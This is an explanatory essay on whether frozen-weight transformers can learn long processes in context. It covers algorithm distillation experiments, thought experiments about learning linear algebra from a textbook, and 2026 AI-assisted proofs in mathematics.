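The experiments closest to Byrnes's thought experiment are in the field of in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as the study of agents that solve new tasks without updating any parameters, by using additional context such as their past observations and actions.

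Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to train a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm. They trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents on thousands of small tasks and saved every move and reward, from the first random attempts to convergence. A four-layer transformer then learned to predict the agents' next moves from stretches of these records. Because the agents kept improving, the researchers reasoned that a model could predict them well only by inferring how well an agent was playing and how it would play after learning a bit more. They then froze the transformer's weights and let it act in new tasks, with its own moves and rewards as input.

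| Task | What the student has to find out | Teacher | How the student did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levers with random payouts | Which levers pay | UCB | Nearly as well as the teacher |
| Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid | Which of 81 squares is the goal | A3C with 100 parallel copies | Level with a strong reference agent |
| Dark Key-to-Door, same grid | Where an invisible key and door are | A3C with 100 parallel copies | Level with the reference agent |
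| Watermaze, a pool seen in 3D | Where a hidden platform is | A deep Q-network with 16 parallel copies | Within 13 percent of the reference agent |

UCB is a simple rule that adds a bonus to each lever's average payout so far, with larger bonuses for rarely tried levers, and pulls the lever with the highest total. A3C is a standard algorithm for training a neural network. The reference agent had trained directly for reward over several consecutive episodes (attempts at the task). In the grids and the pool, the student's score started low and rose from one episode to the next, much faster than the teacher's had, though the teacher ended up slightly higher.

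Some comparisons suggest that the records of learning mattered. A transformer with the same design, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to improve. The student needed an input spanning two to four episodes to become nearly optimal in Dark Room. It also needed many tasks to learn from. In Key-to-Door, which has 6,561 combinations of key and door, students trained on 18 tasks or fewer didn't learn at all in new ones, and the best results came from training on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks.

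In a further experiment, Laskin and colleagues trained a single copy of A3C for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 tasks, but showed the transformer only every tenth episode. The transformer learned to improve much faster than A3C did. They called this a more data-efficient learning algorithm, but there is a less exciting explanation.

### Learning where the goal is

The forum post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* pointed out that a student has to learn very little in Dark Room. The goal stays in the same place from episode to episode, so a student can return to where it last found a reward and otherwise wander like a beginner. This rule needs no general method of learning, and it would fail at any task that isn't about returning to a place.

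The post also explains why imitating experts didn't work. Experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no failed episodes, and a student can't learn from them to act differently after a failure. According to the post, it would have been impressive if a student trained on Dark Room had then learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

The agent has to find only one square out of 81, which takes log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits, or a key and a door, which together take 12.7 bits. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ideal player can solve either task in four episodes. Everything else that matters, such as how to move around the grid, is the same in every task and can be in the weights before the test begins, whereas a Q-network that starts Breakout with random weights has no such knowledge.

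Byrnes compares the students to someone who watches a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent, then uses the same strategy to win in five minutes. The second player learned faster only because they had seen how to beat this opponent, and they didn't learn how to work out a strategy themselves. Similarly, a student can improve faster than its teacher because it already knows what good play looks like.

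The way researchers train these students makes such a result more likely. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derived what a perfect imitator would do:

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M),

where x is the record so far, a is the next move and M is a task. They read this as the model first inferring which task it faces, then acting as the teacher would in that task.

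But if x contains everything the teacher has seen, inferring the task M doesn't change the prediction. The teacher doesn't know the task either, so its next move depends only on x, and P(a | x, M) is the same for every M. The perfect imitator is then identical to the teacher's learning algorithm.

Guessing the task becomes useful when part of the record is missing, because the teacher's weights then reflect practice that the student's data doesn't include. The student predicts best if it infers the goal's location from a few clues and acts like an agent that has already practised going there. Laskin and colleagues' students were in this position, since they received only a few episodes from a much longer run. With the parallel teachers, they received the record of one copy, although the teacher's weights had been trained on the experience of all the copies. When the researchers removed nine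 episodes out of ten, they removed most of what the teacher had learned from.

*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) provides stronger evidence for the critics, although its purpose was to reduce the resources the method needs. Instead of records of learning, the researchers used artificial histories, which they produced by adding noise to the moves of policies (fixed rules for choosing moves). Students trained on these histories still learned to find new goals in both Dark Room and Key-to-Door. They can't have copied a teacher's way of learning, because no teacher was learning. Laskin and colleagues' students may still have copied one, but success on these two tasks can't show that they did.

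### The levers as an exception

The lever experiments are stronger evidence that the student learned how to learn. During training, 95 percent of the rewards came from odd-numbered levers, and during the test the same share came from even-numbered ones. A student that had only learned where rewards usually were in training would have done badly on the test. Laskin and colleagues' student did nearly as well as UCB, while the reference agent and the imitator of experts did not adapt. So the student seems to have learned something close to the teacher's rule.

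UCB, however, uses only how often it has pulled each lever and how much each has paid, and a transformer can add these up in parallel, as it can count coin flips. A frozen model that imitates UCB has learned a process of learning, but one that doesn't need many serial steps.

Ma and colleagues used UCB as the teacher for a test of memory. Their students trained on 1,000 sets of levers. Each record consisted of 50 pulls, 50 meaningless moves without reward, and 50 more pulls. They compared three models on 100 new sets:

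- A transformer with a short input lost the first 50 pulls during the interruption and had to explore all over again.
- A transformer with an input long enough for the whole record coped with interruptions of 50 moves but got much worse when they lasted 100 or 200.
- Their own model, which repeatedly compresses the older part of the record into a fixed number of vectors, matched UCB at 100 and 200 moves too.

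Each compression starts from the result of the previous one, so the third model is recurrent and its serial depth grows with the length of the record. This is the kind of model davmre had in mind. The levers don't require the extra depth, so the model's advantage here comes from better memory.

When the teacher was an algorithm called PPO, the recurrent model also scored higher than ordinary algorithm distillation on Dark Room and Key-to-Door, and it generally did as well or better on simulated robot-arm tasks. Each type of robot task had 50 versions for training and 50 for testing, which differed in where the objects and goals were, so in these tasks too the agent mostly had to find out where something was.

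### Agents trained on more varied tasks

If the test tasks are too similar to the training tasks, the obvious remedy is to train on more varied tasks. A commenter called glazgogabgolab offered Byrnes two examples. The first was *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which Kirsch et al. (2023) trained transformers by supervised learning on recorded experience from reinforcement learning. They multiplied the number of tasks with random projections, which scramble the numbers in the agent's observations. The agents then had to learn to control simulated machines that weren't in the training data, such as a two-legged runner and a cart balancing a pole.

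The discussion that followed was about a graph of 31 episodes in which the PPO teacher does no better than chance while the student improves quickly. glazgogabgolab first thought the student had surpassed its teacher. Byrnes objected that nobody can learn to improve by copying a teacher that isn't improving, so the training records must have continued well beyond episode 31. glazgogabgolab agreed. One of the students had trained on every eighth episode, so its teacher must have run about eight times as long.

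They did not settle the question of the new machines. glazgogabgolab still thought that learning to control them was evidence of a general ability, though less confidently than before. Byrnes found the curves hard to interpret without scores for a random player or one that does nothing, and he suspected that the PPO agents in the comparison were unusually weak.

The second example was OmniRL. *ICR-RL* (2025) explains that OmniRL's training tasks come from a generator that produces large numbers of artificial worlds with random rules for what each action does and which actions earn rewards. The records come from several types of policy instead of a single teacher. By glazgogabgolab's account, the resulting agent improves steadily on standard tasks it has never seen, but doesn't beat decent PPO agents trained on those tasks. It also works only where situations and actions are discrete. OmniRL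 is a good answer to the complaint that all the tasks are variations of one, but it leaves open whether an agent can discover strategies better than those in its records.

Byrnes found the same gap in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which another commenter had recommended. The paper replaces the transformer with a state-space model. Byrnes wrote that none of the four learning curves in its opening figure shows the student doing better than it had seen the teacher do. He thought that if the researchers had seen a student invent its own strategy, they would have put that in the title.

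### Stopping the records before the teacher peaks

Byrnes proposed stopping the recording well before the teacher reaches its best performance, training a student on the shortened records, and letting the student play for as long as the teacher eventually did. If the student has learned how the teacher learns, its score should keep rising past anything in the records, along roughly the same curve as the teacher's. If it has learned only how the teacher plays at various stages, its score should level off near what the teacher was scoring when the recording stopped. Byrnes found it suspicious that none of the papers he had read reported such a test, since the test needs only one environment.

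Breakout would suit the test because a Q-network learns the game's best-known strategy late in training. The network digs a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball slips through and breaks bricks from behind. The researchers could end every record before the first tunnel and see whether the student ever digs one.

A higher score alone would not show that the student had learned anything about learning. Suppose an early teacher moves the right way 60 percent of the time and makes random mistakes otherwise. A student that always makes the teacher's most probable move will be right every time and score far higher just by leaving out the mistakes. The test therefore needs a strategy like the tunnel, which no amount of averaging over the records would produce.

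A flat curve could be misleading too. The transformers that tracked permutations failed abruptly on sequences longer than those in training, and a student might likewise stop improving because the test is longer than its training records. The researchers could avoid this by giving some teachers a much lower learning rate. Those teachers' records could then be as long as the whole test and still end before the first tunnel.

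Several published experiments come close to this design. In the noise experiments, students trained on histories from suboptimal policies outperformed those policies, even though the data included no optimal player. But the tasks were again Dark Room and Key-to-Door, where a student can outperform the policy just by avoiding its random mistakes.

Ma and colleagues report a less encouraging result for Key-to-Door, where their PPO teacher performed poorly. They say this limited both their own model and ordinary algorithm distillation. Two other methods scored higher, but one needed the optimal moves during training and the other needed a target score.

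Tarasov and colleagues created data that would fit the test almost exactly. For their grid tasks, they recorded agents that learned by Q-learning, then split the records into early, middle and late thirds and used each as a separate training set. A student trained on the early third is in the position Byrnes describes. But they mainly asked whether students do better when they train for reward instead of imitation, and they express scores relative to an expert's. To answer Byrnes's question, one would compare the early-third student with the best episodes in its training set and then with the teacher's later episodes.

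A commenter on Byrnes's post trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, to imitate 50 steps of UCB and reported that it kept learning successfully up to step 100. This lends some support to davmre's suggestion that a recurrent model could pick up an update rule. But UCB's rule is very short, and continuing to apply it requires only more counting.

### Training for reward instead of imitation

Frozen models can do better than the players in their records if training tells them which moves were good. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, point out that algorithm distillation needs records that run from random to nearly optimal play, and that plain imitation of mediocre players produces mediocre play. They gave each recorded move a weight of

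exp(A / η),

where A is the move's advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than the player's average move in that situation, and η controls how strongly the weights differ. With η = 1, a move that is one point better than average counts about 7.4 times as much as one that is one point worse. A second transformer estimates the advantages from the records. On lever problems, the resulting students matched the best known algorithms. On two navigation tasks and two control tasks, they were often about as good as students trained on optimal moves, even though they had never seen any.

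Tarasov and colleagues replaced imitation with Q-learning. The transformer learned from the records to estimate the value of each move and picked the move with the highest value. Across all their grid datasets, the best version scored 28.8 percent higher on new goals than algorithm distillation. In a more difficult grid environment, the reward-based methods scored twice as high as algorithm distillation. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models with reinforcement learning across several episodes, and the models keep the full transcript of earlier attempts in their input.

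These results suggest that some of the students' limits come from imitation itself, since the reward-based students in Tarasov and colleagues' comparison had no more layers than the imitators. They don't contradict davmre, because none of the tasks clearly needs more steps of learning than a pass can perform or shortcut. They also don't refute Byrnes's broader claim that no training method can teach a frozen model to learn as a Q-network does. A student that picks better moves from a record has learned far less than one that starts a complicated game as a beginner and becomes an expert.

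Researchers could separate these explanations by running the cut-off test on four students: a fixed-depth transformer and a recurrent model, each trained once by imitation and once for reward. Imitation is the obstacle if only the two reward-trained students discover the tunnel, and depth is the obstacle if only the two recurrent students do. If all four fail, Byrnes's position would look considerably stronger, since he expects that training won't find a second learning algorithm inside a network even when the network has room for it.

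## A new field of mathematics given only as a textbook

Learning from a textbook should be easier than learning as a Q-network does, because someone else has already made the discoveries. Byrnes doubts that a frozen model could learn a new field even this way. In the comments on his post, he proposes training a language model from scratch on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its input. The model could write unlimited notes, but its weights would stay fixed. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the textbooks or develop the subject further. Nobody had run the experiment when he described it in spring 2026.

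### From matrices to eigenvectors

A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which points in a different direction, but it turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. Mathematicians call (1, 1) an eigenvector of A, with eigenvalue 3. In general, v is an eigenvector if it isn't zero and

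Av = λv,

where λ is an ordinary number.

A reader can't understand this formula without knowing what a matrix is and how to multiply a vector by one. Later chapters in turn build on eigenvectors. Eigenvectors let us apply A ten times to (3, 1) without computing the vectors in between. The vector (3, 1) equals 2 × (1, 1) + (1, −1), and both parts are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the result is 2 × 3¹⁰ × (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (118,099, 118,097).

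Byrnes argues that a model must make sense of the textbook in a single forward pass before it can write one useful token. A layer can't make progress on eigenvectors until earlier layers have worked out matrices and multiplication, so the number of layers limits how many new concepts can build on one another.

Suppose each concept takes 15 layers to work out. A 100-layer model would work out vectors by layer 15, matrices by layer 30, multiplication by layer 45 and eigenvectors by layer 60, with room for two more concepts. Nobody knows the actual number of layers per concept, and it could be 2 or 50.

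After the model writes a token, the next pass uses the same weights, so in Byrnes's words it looks at the textbook "with fresh eyes". He thinks the model's own notes don't help, because they are just more text about concepts it doesn't understand. A person with the same books and a notepad would learn the subject in weeks or months, because her brain changes as she studies. Having her finished notes at the start wouldn't save her much time. Byrnes thinks even the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who developed much of the subject in the 1800s, wouldn't help the model.

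### How a written summary could help

A commenter called Alex agreed that only a sampled token can carry information from a later layer back to an earlier one, but disagreed about how much can get through that way.

For every token it reads, a model stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, each layer compares that token's query vector with the layer's stored keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. The model therefore doesn't have to work out the definition of an eigenvector again for each new token, so "fresh eyes" is somewhat exaggerated. But the model can read each stored vector only at the layer where it was stored. If a 100-layer model needs 60 layers to work out the definition, only the last 40 can use it for later tokens, and the earlier layers process the word "eigenvector" without it.

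Alex's solution is for the model to write a better explanation once it has formed a concept. It might write, "A matrix moves every arrow to a new place, and an eigenvector is an arrow that it stretches without turning." Arrows, stretching and turning are all familiar from training, so the early layers can form the concept as they process the sentence, perhaps by layer 15, and store it at the final full stop. Every later token can use it from layer 16 onwards. The next explanation can build on eigenvectors in the same way, so the chain of concepts can grow longer than the stack of layers.

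Alex also argued that, from the point of view of the next forward pass, there isn't much difference between changing the weights and adding to the stored keys and values. In the simplified attention that von Oswald and colleagues studied, a query q returns

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = Wq, where W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ.

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i. The stored vectors act on the query exactly as a weight matrix W would, and each new token changes W a little. So the same layer can give a different output for the same query after the model has written a good note.

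Another commenter noticed a limit to the comparison. The first layer's keys and values contain almost no context, because they are computed from each token separately. Gradient descent can change the first layer's weights in response to an error at the last layer. Stored keys and values can't carry a correction from later layers back to earlier ones, so the model has to write the correction as text and then read it.

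Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain explanations like the one about arrows, and that some textbooks are better than others, but that no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. Alex thought such a text might exist for a model in the near future, though he had become a little less confident. He argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write analogies that suit its own early layers, to try several explanations, and to notice when one isn't working and look for another. He admitted that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient, but pointed out that people's progress in linear algebra was messy and inefficient too.

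### How far can an explanation shorten the chain?

Some new concepts are easy to restate in old terms. An eigenvector of the matrix A above is a pair of numbers (x, y), not both zero, such that 2x + y = kx and x + 2y = ky for some number k. A model that can do school arithmetic can check this for (1, 1) without having learned what a matrix is.

Restating everything this way soon becomes impractical. If each concept depends on two earlier ones, replacing every new term with its definition doubles the length at each level. A concept ten levels up takes 1,024 basic terms to define, and one twenty levels up takes more than a million. Transformers are good at reading long text in parallel, so longer text can substitute for some depth, but not indefinitely. To handle higher-level concepts, the model has to treat "eigenvector" as a single idea, as mathematicians do. Alex's proposal depends on whether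 a few sentences can give a model that ability, which we can't determine from the number of layers.

A model could also follow the rules mechanically. Byrnes accepts that a language model can in principle compute anything through its context, just as someone can carry out the steps of a Turing machine without knowing what they are for. He doesn't think this is a realistic way to do mathematics. It would let a model check any number of eigenvectors, but it wouldn't help the model work out why anyone should look for them.

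Another commenter, who found Byrnes's argument convincing, wondered whether it would still hold if the architecture were changed so that the first layer could read the last layer's vector from the previous token. The model's representation of an eigenvector would then be available at the start of the next pass. The commenter gave a sceptic's answer, that the first layer's weights still couldn't make use of such a concept. An optimist could reply that those weights only need to contain a rule for learning, while the understanding builds up in the vectors.

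Even if this works, written reasoning may not be able to do the same job, partly because it carries little information between passes. A 100-token note holds at most about 1,700 bits, far less than a single vector. The definition of an eigenvector fits easily in such a note, but what a student learns from weeks of exercises may not fit in the note or even in the vector.

### How to test it

The order of the layers is part of the design, but Byrnes's claim that no text could work is empirical. A single text that worked would refute it, but however many texts failed, a better one might still work. Whether training can teach a model to write such texts is also an empirical question.

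Researchers could sort test questions by how many new concepts are stacked on top of one another, then give them to the model under different conditions:

| What the model gets | What Byrnes would expect | What Alex would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook in the input, no notes | Fails beyond a few levels | Fails beyond a few levels |
| Textbook and its own notes | No real improvement | Perhaps a small improvement |
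| The same, after practice at writing useful notes in other subjects | No real improvement | Gets further with each good note |
| Further training on the textbook | Does better than with notes | Does better, at least at first |

The last row is needed as a control. Linear algebra is used throughout physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning, so a model that has seen none of this may be weaker overall. If it still fails after its weights have changed, the frozen weights weren't the main problem.

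The third row resembles a proposal in *When Memories Get Good* to train a model to write memories and documentation, and reward it for how well it can use them later. A length penalty would keep the memories short enough to fit in the input. The author hadn't tried this, and warns that the notes might become so dense that people could hardly read them.

The best-known similar experiment used a language instead of a branch of mathematics. Kalamang, spoken in western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and about 400 pairs of example sentences, could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated examples and very little from the explanations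 of grammar. This mildly supports Byrnes, since those explanations are the part most like a mathematics textbook. But a new language mostly gives new names to familiar things, so success at translating it wouldn't have told us much about whether a model could learn an unfamiliar concept such as eigenvectors from a textbook.

### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Researchers can remove everything written after a certain date from the training data, rather than a single subject. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in February 2026. He would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*, 2026). In his view, a system that passed would have artificial general intelligence, meaning all the cognitive abilities that humans have.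 He still favoured the test when he shortened his forecast for such a system to two or three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

Scoring the answer would be fairly easy. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. It also predicts that the sun bends starlight twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911. The mathematics of curved spaces already existed too, so Einstein's task was to connect it with gravity.

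Hassabis's test is more demanding than Byrnes's because the model has no textbook on general relativity, but less demanding because the model is allowed to keep changing its weights. Einstein spent eight years on the problem, and Hassabis's proposal sets no limit on how long a system can retrain. Hassabis thinks current systems lack this ability. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes him as saying that models are "kind of frozen" once companies release them. A system that passed by continually retraining itself would meet his standard without contradicting Byrnes.

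If a model trained only on text from before 1911 failed to discover general relativity, the failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from that period than modern models train on. Ranke-4B, which researchers in Zurich and Cologne trained on text from before 1913, has only 4 billion parameters. Its size alone could explain a failure, so we couldn't attribute the failure to its frozen weights. The shortage of text would be worse for linear algebra, because the training data would have to predate Cayley's main paper on matrices, published in 1858. A success would also need careful checking, because a modern footnote in a scanned book or a question that hints at curved space could give the answer away.

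### New concepts in the mathematics of autumn 2026

In the spring, Byrnes supported his prediction with his impression that mathematicians generally thought language models had achieved a lot but had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. He thought models were good at using and combining concepts from their training text, which covers so much that they can achieve a lot without new ones.

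On October 6, OpenAI released new mathematical results produced by AI. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answer a standard method gives is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal tampering.

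Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes, she describes the code in OpenAI's proof as "completely new", bizarre and alien. It is a recursive construction, different from the two codes she would have expected, and she still suspects that a proof exists with a more natural code. The code is a new mathematical object by any ordinary standard, and the proof relies on it. Aaronson also lists a faster way to multiply matrices that takes a completely different approach from earlier ones.

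So AI systems have now contributed something conceptually new. It is less clear whether the code amounts to a new frame, a way of thinking that other mathematicians will take up. Moshkovitz found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, and Aaronson thought that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs.

Moshkovitz then ran something close to a small version of Byrnes's experiment. She asked Astra what properties one part of the construction had, and it answered by combining statements from all over the paper. Unless OpenAI had already trained Astra on the proof, the concept was in its input but not in its training data. But this was only one new concept, in a field that Astra's training had covered well. A model new to linear algebra would have to learn dozens of concepts, each building on others that were also new.

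Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and several independent checking programs confirmed it.

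In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would almost certainly require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to have come from a new connection. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, it adapts a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he isn't yet an expert in the parts it contributed.

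In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. By his measure, the Riemann proof covers 12 fields, the most of the five proofs, and 29 percent of the links between its steps join different fields. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. His classification can't establish that. It assigns steps to fields by the names of files and results, so a completely new concept would be put under whichever old field its name resembled.

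Even leading mathematicians don't yet know what the proof contains. Tao said that they had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it (The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*), and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that extracting the ideas will probably take years. But Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, then with extreme effort to 76,000, and that some of the field's best mathematicians are starting to understand it.

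A good concept usually shortens a proof, because you can define it once and use it many times. A proof more than fifty times longer than necessary might mean that the system is very good at taking the next step and less good at finding the right abstraction, or that nobody asked it to be brief.

### Did the weights change?

None of these accounts mentions any change to Claude's weights during the work. If the weights stayed fixed, the proof is strong evidence for part of Alex's case. Its seventeen million lines are probably far more than Claude can read at once, so most of the proof must have been out of view at any moment. Claude could still build on earlier results, because using one in Lean requires only its name and statement, not the thousands of lines that prove it. Each statement works like one of Alex's summaries. A model with fixed weights can therefore build many levels of results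 in text, each relying on short descriptions of the levels below.

Byrnes can reply that Claude already understood nearly all the words in those descriptions. Its training had put centuries of number theory into its weights, and his experiment would remove that knowledge. He had also argued that an earlier system, which used Lean, differed from human mathematics because Lean gave the model feedback on which proofs were right, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker. And Alpöge was learning the whole time, with a brain whose connections do change.

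Hassabis had made a similar distinction in January, when he said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one (quoted in Marcus 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes a shorter version from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, "LLMs can't jump". The autumn results mostly answer questions that people had asked, so they don't contradict this. Still, anyone who makes the claim should explain in advance what would count as a jump. A determined critic could have called Cayley's matrices a recombination too, since they grew out of systems of equations that mathematicians had long been solving.

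The model's internal reasoning would be better evidence than the proofs themselves. It could show whether a model that defines something new early on later uses the definition fluently or has to go back to the details each time. OpenAI has published this reasoning for only ten of its papers, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), but ten would be enough to start looking.

### Writing the textbook into the weights

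If the trouble is that the weights stay fixed while the model reads, one could change them. A commenter called mishka recommended Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The correction takes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Normally a training process finds them over many steps. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network that reads a document and produces the correction immediately, by guessing where training would have ended up.

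This would deal with the problem of fresh eyes. Once the concept of a matrix is in the weights, even the early layers can use it, and the next pass doesn't need 30 layers to rebuild it. But the second network also has a limited number of layers, so if it reads the whole textbook at once, it faces the same chain of unfamiliar concepts that the original model did. It would have to go chapter by chapter instead, reading about matrices, updating the model, and then reading about eigenvectors with the updated model's help. The number of serial steps would then grow with the number of chapters.

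Byrnes called such methods cool ideas but didn't count them as real continual learning, in which he thinks a system has to build on what it has learned and discover things that nobody has shown it. A method that stores a document's contents doesn't do this, however quickly it works. Part of the difficulty is the limited size of the correction. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares LoRA to sticky notes, which are fine for correcting a cookbook but not for turning it into a motorcycle repair manual. Another commenter asked whether a correction as large as the model itself would qualify. That would remove the size limit, but the system would still need a way to find ideas worth storing.

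Byrnes says that if a system collected new text and retrained on it, the learning would come from the program that runs the training, not from anything the model had picked up by imitation. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When someone pointed to recent progress in mathematics as a reason to think otherwise, he did not argue further and said that time would tell.

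AI companies are likely to run a slow version of this experiment anyway, since later models will probably be trained on the papers from autumn 2026. Researchers could give a set of open problems where the new code might help to two copies of the same model, one with OpenAI's paper in its input and the other trained on it. If only the copy trained on the paper finds new uses for the code, Byrnes is probably right that understanding has to be in the weights.

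## Imitating a human expert for a second, a day or a month

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so the process behind it is usually human thought, which can take half a second or a month. Human thought is also the starting point for two general replies to the argument that a fixed-depth transformer can't learn long processes. One is that a brain also gets through few serial steps in any one moment, so the argument would prove that people can't learn long processes either. The other is that a model that imitates an expert closely enough doesn't need the expert's process.

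### A hundred steps in half a second

A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a face in about half a second. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard calculated that, at 5 milliseconds per step, half a second has room for a chain of 100 steps. The AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks, so Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must work very differently, with huge numbers of neurons computing in parallel. Their estimate became known as the 100-step rule.

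Feldman and Ballard's figure of 100 steps is a rough estimate. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues briefly showed people photographs and found that their brain activity differed within 150 milliseconds depending on whether the picture contained an animal. That leaves time for only about 30 steps. But a neuron may do more in one step than Feldman and Ballard assumed. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated neuron from the cortex. If each neuron counts as seven layers, 100 steps become 700. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that the rule only limits how the brain's hardware can carry out mental operations, and can't be used to infer what those operations are.

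By any of these counts, half a second of thought has a serial depth similar to that of a forward pass, which is about 200 steps for a 100-layer model. Dividing a 50-digit number by 7 on paper takes several minutes, or tens of thousands of neural steps, and half a second has room for about a hundred. A child who knows the method can still divide numbers that nobody has divided before, because the child has learned a rule that takes only a moment to apply and keeps the intermediate results on paper. If limited depth meant that a transformer could learn only the results of a long process, the same argument should apply to brains, and people could have learned only the answers.

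The rebuttal therefore refutes the claim that a small budget per moment by itself prevents a learner from acquiring a long process. In the dialogue between habryka and dxu, dxu uses the brain this way and concludes that general reasoning must come from recurrence, because nobody can hold an entire long problem in mind at once. habryka thinks that even a single forward pass could do any task humans can do, if it were long enough. At 200 steps per second, a month of full-time study (160 hours) comes to about 115 million steps, so the pass would need about 58 million layers. Nobody could build such a model, but the example shows that the obstacle is size.

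### What carries over to the next moment

The usual answer to the rebuttal is that a person can spend longer than half a second on a hard problem. Each moment of thought begins where the last one ended, and the effort leaves lasting changes in the connections between neurons. Defenders of language models reply that a model can also take longer, by writing more.

They are right about the number of steps. By the counts above, a 100-layer model goes through as many serial steps for one token as a brain does in a second. It would match the month of study after 576,000 tokens, which takes about three hours at 50 tokens per second. The remaining differences from the student are that much less information passes from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next, the weights stay fixed, and pretraining doesn't teach the passes to work together.

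habryka explains the last of these with a simple picture of the mind. If a mind is in state S₁ now and S₂ a moment later, there must be some rule R with

R(S₁) = S₂, R(S₂) = S₃,

and so on, leaving aside what the senses add. A model trained on the states themselves would learn the rule and could reason for as long as a person does. But text doesn't contain the states, and the only change a language model can make to its input is to add a token.

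During pretraining, the model also only continues the human's text, not its own. Training therefore doesn't penalise it for choosing a token that makes its own later tokens harder to get right. People learn over many attempts which habits of thought lead to mistakes, while a model trained only on prediction may make the same mistake every time. habryka calls such a model a "1-token reasoner". A 100-token reasoner would choose its first 99 tokens partly for their effect on the hundredth.

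dxu doubts that this matters so much. AlphaZero's network learned from searches that examined 800 positions, yet it still improves play when the search examines far more. dxu finds it very unlikely that a model would learn a kind of reasoning that works for 2,048 tokens and then stops working. However, something like this did happen to the transformers that tracked cup swaps, which were accurate up to about their training length and then failed abruptly. AlphaZero also has an easier job, because an ordinary program runs the search and asks the network about one position at a time. The network's task is the same whether the tree has 800 positions or 8 million. A model that reasons in writing has to do the search program's work as well.

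habryka expected that without training on whole answers, models wouldn't gain much from more time to think. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning is training of this kind, and AI companies have since made it a standard part of building their models.

### Too wide and too shallow?

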